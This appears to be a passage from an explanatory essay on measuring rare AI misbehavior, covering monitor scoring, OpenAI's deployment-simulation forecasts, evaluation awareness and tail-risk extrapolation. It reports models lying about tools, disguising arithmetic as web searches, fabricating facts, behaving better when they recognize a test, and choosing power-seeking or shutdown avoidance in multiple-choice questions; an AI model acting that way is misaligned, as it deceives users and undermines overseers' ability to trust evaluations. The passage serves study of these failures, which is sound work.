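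Nikolopoulos accepts that fixed costs push the threshold up, but argues that in many high-stakes fields the cost of a miss rises roughly in proportion to the rarity of the event. That may be true of bank supervision, but it is a poor general assumption for AI misuse. If a chatbot's harmless traffic doubles, the base rate of attacks halves, but each missed attack does as much damage as before.

The drift is consistent with Elkan's rule, in which the threshold depends only on the costs, because that threshold applies to a calibrated probability. A change in the base rate breaks the calibration of Nikolopoulos's scores, so when attacks become rarer, a higher score is needed to reach the same probability.

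Changing only the mix of safe and dangerous cases leaves AUC unchanged, so rarity alone can't support Nikolopoulos's further argument that AUC approaches 1 as events become rarer and stops distinguishing good detectors from bad ones. *Behavior of prediction performance metrics with rare events* (2025) used simulations based on records of suicide attempts and found that the reliability of AUC estimates depended on the number of events, not how rare they were. The bias was close to zero with 1,000 events, whereas Nikolopoulos's rarest simulations had as few as 20. Detectors C and D illustrate the stronger objection to AUC.

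### OpenAI's combined score

OpenAI's work on monitorability, which asks how well a monitor can detect a model's behavior from its written reasoning, does use a combined score that ignores the base rate. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) gives the basic version of this score, g-mean², which comes from Guan and colleagues (2025):

g-mean² = sensitivity × specificity.

The product of sensitivity and specificity is the square of their geometric mean. It is zero for a monitor that never warns and for one that always warns. *A Comprehensive Survey on Rare Event Prediction* (2023) recommends the geometric mean because a low value reveals poor detection of rare events even when a model does well on common ones.

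*Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) describes a score for monitors in experiments where researchers add a cue, such as a hint toward a particular answer, to some questions. The monitor reads the model's reasoning and judges whether the cue influenced the answer. The score multiplies sensitivity by the geometric mean of two specificities, one for questions without the cue and one for questions with the cue where the model didn't give the cued answer. A monitor therefore can't score well if it avoids false alarms only on questions without the cue.

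Researchers can't tell whether the cue caused a particular cued answer, because the model might have given that answer anyway. So they estimate the minimum share of cued answers that a useful monitor should flag, and base the monitor's sensitivity on that estimate.

The score works well for comparing how easy different models are to monitor in tests where the behavior is common, but it is less useful for choosing a monitor for real traffic. The detector in the million-conversation example scores 0.899. A detector with sensitivity and specificity both at 95 percent scores slightly higher, at 0.903, but would raise about 50,000 false alarms instead of 1,000.

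## OpenAI's forecasts of misbehavior rates from replayed conversations

OpenAI's monitors can only catch misbehavior once a model is in use. Before release, the company has relied partly on difficult prompts taken from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. These can show whether a new model handles known problems better, but not how often users will see a bad answer. GPT-5.4 gave unsafe answers to 21 percent of the difficult harassment prompts, while in ordinary ChatGPT use, graders flagged only 0.063 percent of its replies for harassment.

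*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes deployment simulation, OpenAI's method for forecasting the second number.

### From an old conversation to a forecast

Suppose OpenAI wants to know how GPT-5.4 will behave while ChatGPT users are still talking to GPT-5.2. The simulation works like this:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent GPT-5.2 conversations. Keep each conversation up to that message and drop the rest.
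2. Have GPT-5.4 write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of the replies to look for new kinds of misbehavior.
4. Have a grading model check the replies for each known kind. The share it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same grader on a sample of GPT-5.4's real replies and compare.

The forecasts are rates per 100,000 turns, where a turn is one reply from the model.

The last step checks the forecast against real replies after release, but GPT-5 Thinking graded both these and the simulated replies. If it misses half of all deceptive replies in both sets, the forecast can still look accurate. Beach forecasters can check their predictions against laboratory counts, which don't depend on their model.

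The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4. It left out business accounts, coding agents, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data. Eleven of the 20 categories were disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violence. Most of the other nine were kinds of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's output.

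Williams and colleagues registered their first GPT-5.4 forecasts on March 6, before the model's release. They then made the simulation more realistic, registered new forecasts on April 20, and first looked at the outcomes on April 21. They therefore couldn't have fitted the new forecasts to the results, but OpenAI didn't have those forecasts when it decided to release the model.

### Predicting a rise or a fall

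The simulation correctly predicted whether a category's real rate would rise or fall in 12 of the 13 cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Predictions based on the difficult prompts were correct in 7 of the 13. All 13 cases involve disallowed content and are pooled from three releases. Only four are from GPT-5.4, and the other nine are retrospective.

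Three of the six wrong predictions from the difficult prompts were for extremism. Every model had a perfect score in that category, so the prompts predicted no change. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the difficult prompts in 7 of 10. For the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and the difficult prompts 9 times, about as often as guessing would be.

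The 12 of 13 figure resembles a sensitivity, because the 13 are changes that really happened. Someone deciding whether to release a model sees only the forecast, so they need a measure closer to precision, the share of predicted changes that turn out to be right. In the published rates, the simulation predicted a change of at least 1.5 times in 12 cases and got the direction right in 10. Both errors involved GPT-5.2, for which the simulation predicted falls in violent content that did not happen.

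### The forecast of "no change"

The main registered hypothesis was that the simulation would beat a "no change" forecast, which assumes that the new model will misbehave as often as the previous one. This forecast is the persistence method applied to AI models.

The registered score measures how surprising the outcome would be if the forecast were right. If graders flag *K* of *N* real replies and the forecast rate is *p*, the score is

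−[*K* × ln *p* + (*N* − *K*) × ln(1 − *p*)] / *N*,

and lower is better. The simulation scored better than "no change" in 11 of 20 categories, but its average was slightly worse. The difference was well within chance (*p* = 0.66).

Three categories largely decided the average:

| Category, per 100,000 turns | Simulation | No change | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 267.7 | 322.3 |
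| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 11.0 | 35.2 |
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 65.0 | 206.8 |

The simulation did much better than the "no change" forecast on lying about tools and much worse on the other two behaviors. The April registration had listed GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which made "no change" look worse than it was. With that error, the average favored the simulation, though not significantly. Williams and colleagues report the mistake and use the corrected result.

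Simpler measures also show little difference between the simulation and the "no change" forecast. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all the forecasts. In the GPT-5.4 data, the median error is about 1.5 for both the simulation and "no change". Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and actual rates on a logarithmic scale. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for "no change". Some kinds of misbehavior are always far more common than others, so any forecast that gets the rough order right will have a high correlation.

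The simulation had a smaller error than the "no change" forecast in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. However, the "no change" forecast was by definition wrong by at least that much in all 11. In the other nine categories, the simulation had the smaller error in three.

The persistence method was easy to beat at Great Lakes beaches. The similar baseline for AI models, which predicts "no change" from the previous model, is harder to beat when the new model behaves much like the old one. But it can't predict a kind of misbehavior that the previous model never showed, just as persistence misses the first bad day of every episode.

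Simulating a new model's replies can reveal kinds of misbehavior that earlier models didn't show, which a forecast based on old rates can't do. When Williams and colleagues went back and audited simulated replies from GPT-5.1, they found calculator hacking, which was new in that model. OpenAI could have found it this way before release. This is only one example, though, and calculator hacking was fairly common.

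The simulation estimated rates more accurately than the difficult prompts did in six of nine categories. The corrected result is barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.047), and Williams and colleagues say it should not count as confirmatory because they corrected the comparison after seeing the outcomes. For the March forecasts, the only ones made before release, the advantage was not significant (*p* = 0.13).

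### The largest error

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched for something. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Over 700,000 turns, the real rate amounts to roughly 246 cases, compared with the 12 forecast. The previous model's rate was 11.0, so OpenAI would have expected the rate to fall by about 85 percent, but it roughly tripled.

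Such an error can arise because users start different conversations with the new model, or because the simulation runs the model differently from the real product. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. Any gap between the simulated and real rates then had to come from the simulation, and this gap explained most of the error. With a perfectly realistic simulation, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. They suspect the main cause was a difference, since fixed, between their software for running the model and ChatGPT's.

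That explanation is plausible for a behavior that depends on a browsing tool. But this test needs a model's real conversations, so a developer can't run it on a new model before release and can only run it on the old one. For its July 2026 GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI had GPT-5.5 replay its own conversations. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behavior. Several of the errors for misaligned behavior were too large to be noise.

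The same card reports a forecast of 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in that family. The simulation found no calculator hacking. Because an earlier forecast was off by a factor of 21, this result is reassuring only if the simulation can now reproduce calculator hacking in a model known to do it.

OpenAI also acknowledges that it couldn't fairly check its GPT-5.5 forecasts, because it had changed the simulation so much that the real rates were no longer comparable. A developer could avoid this problem by keeping the old graders and settings and using them once more after release, even if it has since built better ones.

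Coding agents are harder to simulate because they edit files and call outside services. OpenAI has another model make up the tools' responses. In one test, a judge model saw a real session and a simulated one and tried to pick the real one. It chose wrongly 11.6 percent of the time at first, and 49.5 percent of the time, close to chance, when the tool simulator could also consult the original session, the code as it stood at the time, records of past tool calls, and read-only network services. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the simulation predicted more serious misbehavior than GPT-5.5 had shown, and in internal use OpenAI saw an increase of similar size.

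### Counting underestimates more heavily

Most of the study's analysis uses a factor error, which is the larger of the forecast and actual rates divided by the smaller. If the true rate is 10 per 100,000, forecasts of 5 and 20 both have an error of 2, but they affect a release decision differently. A developer relying on the forecast of 20 might delay a model or add safeguards it didn't need, while relying on the forecast of 5 would expose users to twice as much harm as the developer expected.

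The registered score penalizes an overestimate more than an underestimate by the same factor. If the true rate is 10 per 100,000, it penalizes a forecast of 20 about 1.6 times as much as a forecast of 5.

The simulation's large errors were all underestimates. Nine of the 20 GPT-5.4 forecasts were too low by a factor of more than 1.5. The largest overestimate, for self-harm, was by a factor of about 1.5.

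A simple asymmetric score measures each error in doublings and multiplies underestimates by a weight *w*:

- If the forecast is too low, the penalty is *w* × log₂(actual / forecast).
- If it is too high, the penalty is log₂(forecast / actual).

With *w* = 3, the forecast of 5 in the example has a penalty of 3 and the forecast of 20 has a penalty of 1. The next table applies this score to the published GPT-5.4 rates and shows average penalties, so lower is better.

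| Weight on underestimates | Simulation, all 20 categories | No change, all 20 | Simulation, without calculator hacking | No change, without calculator hacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **0.81** | 0.85 | **0.62** | 0.80 |
| 2 | 1.49 | **1.38** | **1.11** | 1.27 |
| 5 | 3.54 | **2.96** | **2.58** | 2.68 |

The simulation is slightly better than "no change" when underestimates and overestimates count equally. "No change" is better once an underestimate counts as more than about 1.3 times as bad as an overestimate, a weighting most people would accept for safety forecasts. But this reversal depends heavily on calculator hacking. Without that category, the simulation stays ahead until the weight reaches roughly 9. If OpenAI has fixed the cause of the error in that category, the simulation is the better forecast for most reasonable weights.

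The score still treats all categories as equally serious. An error in forecasting sexual content involving minors counts the same as an error in forecasting needless requests for confirmation, so a developer would also want to weight categories by harm.

A developer who considers underestimates worse should also publish higher forecasts. Under this score, the best forecast has a probability of *w* / (1 + *w*) of being at or above the true rate. If *w* is 3, that is the 75th percentile of the rates the developer considers plausible, rather than the median.

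### The rarest behavior a simulation can find

The study's registration gives a detection limit of about 0.003 percent, or 1 reply in 35,000. OpenAI's summary of the same research gives a different kind of limit, saying the method can't be expected to measure behavior rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

The registered limit applies to the audit after release, which looked for new kinds of misbehavior in about 700,000 real conversations. Williams and colleagues assumed that the audit would find any kind that appeared at least 10 times. They allowed for up to 10 new kinds and wanted at most a 5 percent chance of missing any of them, which leaves a 0.5 percent chance for each. The chance of seeing fewer than 10 cases falls to 0.5 percent when a behavior is common enough to appear 20 times on average, which is 0.00286 percent of 700,000 conversations.

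OpenAI doesn't explain the 1 in 200,000 figure, but each of the three older models contributed about 200,000 conversations. A behavior that rare would appear once on average in a sample of that size, and not at all 37 percent of the time. Below roughly this rate, such a sample would often contain no cases to count. The registered limit is instead the rate at which a careful audit becomes very likely to find a new problem.

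The audit found no new kind of misbehavior in GPT-5.4. If the audit's assumptions hold, this rules out new kinds more common than 1 in 35,000. In a service that sends 100 million replies a day, a new misbehavior just below that limit could occur about 2,860 times a day, and one at 1 in 200,000 would occur 500 times. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10 percent chance of appearing in a simulation of a million, so developers need other methods to find failures that rare.

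Zero counts cause a separate problem. If the simulation finds no cases and the forecast is therefore zero, a single real case makes both the factor error and the registered penalty infinite. Williams and colleagues avoid this with Jeffreys smoothing, which replaces *K* / *N* with

(*K* + ½) / (*N* + 1).

With no cases in 200,000 replies, the smoothed rate is 0.25 per 100,000. That is a reasonable central estimate but not a safety margin, since the 95 percent upper bound is 1.5 per 100,000, six times higher. Smoothing also makes the rates of rare categories unstable. With the same sample size, going from no cases to one triples the smoothed rate, so a "large change" in a very rare category may reflect a single reply.

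Smoothing can't make forecasts accurate when a test has stopped finding failures. GPT-5.4 gave no unsafe answers to the difficult prompts about nonviolent wrongdoing. Williams and colleagues used the relationship between earlier models' test scores and real rates to turn that result into a forecast of 0.7 unsafe replies per 100,000 real replies, but the actual rate was 11.4 per 100,000.

### When the model recognizes a test

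Evaluation awareness means that a model recognizes it is being tested. If it then behaves better than usual, the test will underestimate misbehavior. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2 percent of cases when it suspects nothing and in 0.2 percent when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes 90 percent of the test cases, the measured rate will be

0.9 × 0.2% + 0.1 × 2% = 0.38%,

about a fifth of the rate when it suspects nothing.

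Williams and colleagues measured test awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked the model whether a conversation was a test, searched its reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment, and looked for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about how people oversee or grade it.

| Measure | Real traffic | Simulation | Alignment tests | Capability tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identified as a test when asked | 5.38% | 5.12% | 99.99–100% | 98.9–100% |
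| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% | 0% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.9–76.0% | 0.84–29.1% |

The first row exaggerates the problem, because the capability tests include competition mathematics, and a model that calls an exam question a test has not necessarily changed its behavior. The metagaming figures for alignment tests are more worrying, because the model brought up oversight without being asked. Monitors also judged that this reasoning influenced the model's decisions far more in alignment tests than in simulated conversations. A reply to the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests that tool errors and unexpected file changes are one trigger for this reasoning, in both real and simulated traffic.

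Later evidence is less reassuring. OpenAI simulated 54,218 internal coding tasks for its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehavior, and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6 percent of tasks, compared with 2.8 percent for Sol and 0.76 percent in the original sessions. The original sessions came from a mix of models, so differences between models, rather than the simulation, may explain part of the gap.

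When OpenAI excluded every task where either model's reasoning showed awareness of being tested, Astra still had about 57 percent fewer serious flags than Sol. This is good evidence against the simplest explanation, that Astra behaved well only when it recognized a test. It isn't conclusive, because the exclusion catches only awareness that appears in written reasoning, and Astra controls its written reasoning better than Sol does, according to the same card. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, ran its own tests and found signs of awareness in 41 to 51 percent of Astra's responses, depending on how long the model reasoned. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehavior in those tests were not substantial evidence either way.

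### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested a substitute called WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users got free access to older ChatGPT models in return for sharing their chats. Sheahan and Carroll had five newer OpenAI models write the final reply in about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the misbehavior rates with those in real use.

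The forecasts were rough but informative. Williams and colleagues put the average error at a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private data. WildChat also predicted which of two models would misbehave less in a category 64 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. The range of errors was wide, with 95 percent of Sheahan and Carroll's forecasts within a factor of about 11. (They also mention a rate of 0.003 percent, but only because a behavior that common has a 95 percent chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 replies.)

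Forecasts based on WildChat conversations were least accurate for the six categories most closely tied to agents and tools, such as lying about tools or falsely claiming to have finished a task. Errors in those categories were about 37 times larger than in the others. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, so they are a poor basis for forecasting how an agent will behave over hours of work.

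Outsiders usually can't see a model's private reasoning either. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behavior only from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0. But forecasts of concealed uncertainty became about three times worse.

Public conversations also allow comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four developers and had GPT-5.4 judge the replies. Eleven of these models also appeared in results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes scenarios, and the two rankings agreed on the order of 53 of 55 pairs. Sheahan and Carroll warn that both rankings may reflect general quality, such as how often a model makes things up, rather than the rare and dangerous behavior that Petri targets. They also acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favor OpenAI models. They got almost the same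 order with o3 as the judge, but o3 is also an OpenAI model and could share that bias.

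## Estimating failures too rare to appear in a test

Two models can have the same average failure rate and pose very different risks. Suppose each fails once in 100,000 answers on average. One fails at that rate on every query, while the other fails 1 percent of the time on one query in 1,000 and never on the rest.

If users send a million different queries once each, each model will fail about ten times, and a short test will probably find nothing wrong with either. But if a user sends the same query 100 times, the chance of seeing at least one failure is 0.1 percent with the even model and 63 percent with one of the patchy model's weak queries.

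The 3/*n* bound and OpenAI's deployment simulation both describe average rates, so neither can distinguish these models.

Real models can fail much more often on some prompts than on others. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) sent 5,694 prompts from a safety benchmark to a small open model, Qwen 2.5 7B, five times each and then, in a separate run, 150 times each. The share of unsafe answers barely changed, from 7.50 to 7.54 percent, but the number of prompts with at least one unsafe answer doubled, from 771 to 1,554. For Gemma 3n E4B, the share stayed at 0.63 percent while the number of failing prompts rose from 84 to 290. Five tries per prompt were enough to estimate the average, but they missed about half of the prompts that could fail on Qwen and most of those on Gemma.

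### Three measures of risk in use

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from each query's elicitation probability, or its own failure rate. Write *p*₁, …, *p*ₙ for the elicitation probabilities of the *n* queries a model will receive. They define three measures:

- Worst-query risk is the largest of them, max(*p*₁, …, *p*ₙ).
- Behavior frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability is above a threshold *τ*.
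- Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when every query gets one answer, 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ).

For 100,000 queries, the even and patchy models compare like this:

| Measure | Even model | Patchy model |
|---|---|---|
| Average failure rate | 0.001% | 0.001% |
| Aggregate risk | 63% | 63% |
| Worst-query risk | 0.001% | 1% |
| Behavior frequency, with *τ* at 0.5% | 0% | 0.1% |

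Aggregate risk is the right measure for accidents among many ordinary users. Worst-query risk matters more when an attacker can find a weak query and keep using it. Behavior frequency indicates how long that search might take. A developer can also try to repair the patchy model's weak queries, but the even model has no particular query to fix.

### Extending a line beyond the test

A test of 1,000 queries probably won't include the worst query out of 100,000. Jones and colleagues estimate its elicitation probability from the riskiest queries in the test, even if none of the sampled answers was harmful. The method first converts each elicitation probability *p* into a score,

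*ψ* = −log(−log *p*),

where log is the natural logarithm. The score rises with *p*, and it spreads out probabilities that are all close to zero. Let *S*(*ψ*) be the share of queries with a score above *ψ*. The central assumption is that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of this share falls along a straight line:

log *S*(*ψ*) = *aψ* + *b*,

with *a* negative. The method fits *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test. To find the score that only one query in *n* exceeds, set *S* to 1/*n*. Then −log *n* = *aψ* + *b*, so

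*ψ* = −(log *n* + *b*) / *a*,

and converting back gives *p* = exp(−exp(−*ψ*)).

The published equation has log *n* − *b* where it should have log *n* + *b*. Suppose one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 1 in 10,000, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 1 in 1,000. The line through those two points has *a* ≈ −8.0 and *b* ≈ −22.4. For 100,000 queries, the correct formula gives a forecast worst-query risk of about 2 percent, while the printed one gives 99 percent. The mistake is probably only in the text, since forecasts made with the printed formula would have been badly wrong. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the equation with the correct sign.

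The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums. For many distributions, the maximum of a large sample approximately follows one of three types of distribution. One of these, the Gumbel distribution, has an upper tail that shrinks exponentially, so the logarithm of the tail is a straight line. Jones and colleagues expect this shape because sending more queries resembles training a model for longer, which improves its predictions along a similar curve. That is a reasonable guess, but it doesn't rule out the other two shapes, so the case for the method depends on how well it forecasts.

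### Forecasts for up to 90,000 queries

The main tests covered 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics and four models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them. Another model wrote 100,000 queries on each topic. Jones and colleagues used test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the risk from the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They compared their line, fitted to the ten highest scores, with a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores.

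The line's forecast was within a factor of ten of the true worst-query risk in 72 percent of cases. The forecast was too low in 34 percent of cases, while the baseline was too low in 72 percent. The next table gives average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten.

| Quantity forecast | Line through the highest scores | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
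| Behavior frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50, even though 72 percent of forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28 percent must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of about 3,000. So the forecasts were usually decent but sometimes very wrong, and a developer wouldn't know in advance which ones to trust.

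Schwarzer and Niekum attribute the tendency to overestimate to the usual way of ranking test scores, which treats the highest score as less rare than it typically is and so makes the fitted line climb too fast. Overestimating is safer than underestimating, but they warn against relying on it as a safety margin, because the size of the overestimate depends on the shape of the tail and the details of the fit.

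Most of these tests measured something narrower than harmful help, usually the probability of one fixed sentence or keyword. The researchers could calculate that probability without sampling any answers, but it misses answers that give the same information in other words. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled each query at least 100 times and searched the answers for a keyword. The average error in worst-query risk was 0.17 orders of magnitude. But the elicitation probabilities were much higher than in the other tests, which leaves less room for large errors on that scale.

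They also tried the method on misaligned choices. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere, under thousands of different system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model). The method's average error was 0.06 orders of magnitude, half the baseline's. They acknowledge that a model's answer to a multiple-choice question may not match what it does when it has real tools.

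### Asking the same question 10,000 times

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured elicitation probabilities by having five open models answer each of 313 harmful requests 10,000 times. The requests used no tricks to get around the models' training, and a judge model decided which answers were harmful. The table compares those results with a single answer to each request, which the model produced by choosing the most likely next word at each step.

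| Model | Queries with a harmful answer on one try | Within 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe on one try. With repeated sampling, Llama at first failed on fewer queries than Qwen, but after 1,000 tries it failed on more. A buyer comparing them would therefore need to know whether users can ask again and, as with pass@k, whether they can recognize a good answer.

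Sampling 10,000 answers to each of 313 queries requires more than three million answers per model, and it still can't measure failures much rarer than 1 in 10,000.

### Sampling from a model that fails more often

Importance sampling reduces that cost. Testers sample from an altered version of the model that fails more often, then correct for the alteration. For a given query, let *P*(*x*) be the chance that the original model gives answer *x*, and let *Q*(*x*) be the chance that the altered model does. Each harmful answer from the altered model counts not as 1 but as

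*w*(*x*) = *P*(*x*) / *Q*(*x*).

The estimate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of samples. It is right on average because the altered model produces answer *x* with probability *Q*(*x*), and *Q*(*x*) × *P*(*x*) / *Q*(*x*) equals *P*(*x*).

Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the altered model once in ten. If the alteration makes every harmful answer 1,000 times as likely, each harmful answer gets a weight of 1/1,000. A thousand samples from the altered model will contain about 100 harmful answers, whose weights add up to about 0.1. Dividing that by the 1,000 samples gives the correct rate of about 1 in 10,000. A thousand samples from the original model would contain no harmful answers 90 percent of the time.

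Angell and colleagues made their altered versions by shifting the models' internal activity away from refusal. They kept the shift small because the weights vary wildly when an altered model's answers differ too much from the original's. Their estimates matched brute force with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and about 500 samples were enough for probabilities near 1 in 10,000. The comparison left out every query for which brute force found no harmful answers, so it doesn't test the method on the rarest failures.

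*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) studied much rarer events. It used two small models and more than 300 events with independently estimated probabilities, some as low as 1 in a billion. In the most easily checked tests, the paper's method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling for events rarer than 1 in 10 million, even counting the training of the altered model. With 128 samples per estimate, 95 percent of the estimates for such events on the smaller model were typically within a factor of about 16.

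This method trains the altered model toward a related signal that is easier to measure, so unlike the method of Angell and colleagues, it doesn't need examples of the failure to start. If the failure is an agent gaining extra permissions and then deleting data, the signal could be the probability of a delete command. Many deletion attempts will fail because the agent lacks permission, but that only wastes samples. A signal that leaves out one route to the failure is much more dangerous, because the altered model may hardly ever take that route.

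Suppose a model fails in two ways, with probabilities of 6 and 4 in 100,000, for a total of 1 in 10,000. The altered model makes the more common failure 1,000 times as likely and leaves the other unchanged. In a run of 1,000 samples, the more common failure will appear about 60 times, each with a weight of 1/1,000. The other will be absent from 96 percent of runs, which will give an estimate near 6 in 100,000, or 40 percent too low. In the remaining runs, it will usually appear once, with a weight of 1, and push the estimate above 1 in 1,000. The estimates are therefore correct on average, but nearly all of them are too low. In a typical run, the observed failures all have the same weight, so testers can't tell from the weights that a failure is missing. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the observed weights can't guarantee coverage of the paths testers don't see.

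Schwarzer and Niekum object that deliberately inducing many severe failures may be dangerous even during a test. This concern matters little for a chatbot whose answers stay in the laboratory, but a great deal for an agent with working tools. It is a good reason to keep improving extrapolation.

### The best estimator depends on the cost of errors

As with OpenAI's forecasts, the penalty for underestimating can determine which method looks best. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared methods for estimating how often a particular token would be a model's top prediction on random inputs. The models were tiny, with one, two and four layers. Earlier researchers had found the true probabilities, between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, by running about 4.3 billion inputs.

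Two of the methods searched for inputs that produce the token, but they often found none of the rarest cases and returned an estimate of zero. Another method tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu's new method was closer to the truth on average, but its errors varied more from token to token.

They scored the methods with a family of penalties. One member of it, for a true probability *q* and an estimate *p*, is

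log(*p*/*q*) + *q*/*p* − 1.

The penalty is 1.4 for an estimate ten times too high and 6.7 for one ten times too low. A small added constant keeps the penalty for an estimate of zero from being infinite. The method that overestimates did best under this score. Under a second score, which counts over- and underestimates about equally, the new method beat it on two of the three models and tied on the third. Neither ranking is more correct, so the choice of score depends on the decision. A developer deciding whether a weapons-related failure is rare enough should prefer the first score, and one deciding where to spend limited testing time might reasonably prefer the second.

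### Tails measured from outside

Importance sampling requires the probabilities of whole answers, and changing a model requires its weights. Outside researchers usually have neither for the leading models. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* describes a method that needs only prompts and answers, and that reaches a rare event through a series of more common ones.

In one experiment, the event was an answer from Claude Sonnet 4.6 of at least 20,000 tokens. The researchers started with 1,000 prompts and kept the tenth with the longest answers, all at least 878 tokens. They varied those prompts, kept only variations whose answers were still that long, and again took the longest tenth. The cutoff rose to 1,719 tokens and then to 8,118. About a third of the final set reached 20,000. Multiplying the shares gives

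0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 ≈ 0.0003,

or about 3 in 10,000. This took 3,700 answers, among which plain sampling would have found only about one case. GPT-5.4 reached the same length on 1.3 percent of prompts, though at a different reasoning setting.

These rates are for runaway length, not harmful acts. Length suits the method because an answer must reach 2,000 tokens before it can reach 20,000. Deleting a database is all-or-nothing, and Yang and colleagues point out that such events may have no natural score that measures progress toward them.

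The prompts were also artificial strings of 40 tokens, generated with the help of a small open model. Using a different small model changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100. The researchers therefore present the results as a way to compare models on a common set of prompts, not as estimates of what users will see.

### Which prompts to test again

A developer who can't run 150 tries on every prompt has to choose which prompts to test more. Broadwater and Broadwater trained a classifier on the results of the first five tries, using the wording and meaning of each prompt, and then used it to rank the prompts that had not yet failed.

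For Qwen, 16 percent of these apparently clean prompts failed at least once in the 150-try run. Among the tenth that the classifier ranked riskiest, 41 percent did. Retesting only that tenth would have found 25.4 percent of the hidden failures for Qwen and 18.7 percent for Gemma, compared with 10 percent for a tenth chosen at random. A much simpler rule, retesting the prompts most similar in meaning to those that had already failed, did nearly as well, finding 24 percent for Qwen and 17 percent for Gemma.

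This improvement takes little effort for a team that wants to find and fix failures, but it still leaves about three-quarters or more of the hidden failures in prompts that nobody retests. The failure rate among the retested prompts will also be higher than the rate for the whole set, just as sampling only the dirtiest beaches would overstate average pollution.

### When the tail is not a straight line

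Extrapolation fails if the deployment queries include a rare, dangerous kind that the test missed. For example, a test of 100 queries has a 90 percent chance of containing none of the queries on which the patchy model is weak. If it contains none, the fitted line describes only the safe queries, and fitting it more carefully will not reveal the others.

Schwarzer and Niekum found large forecasting errors when they tested eleven open models, with up to 32 billion parameters, on real WildChat messages marked as toxic. They based the risk score on the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. With 44 test prompts, the forecast was too low for all eleven models. At the deployment size where each model's typical forecast was worst, the true figure was 5 to 246 times the forecast. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast.

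Forty-four prompts is a very small test, and larger tests should give better forecasts. But simply raising the forecasts wouldn't solve the problem, because in a separate check of five scores with 5,000 test prompts, the average forecast was too high for four. Some of those scores appear to have a ceiling, so their highest values level off while the forecast line keeps rising.

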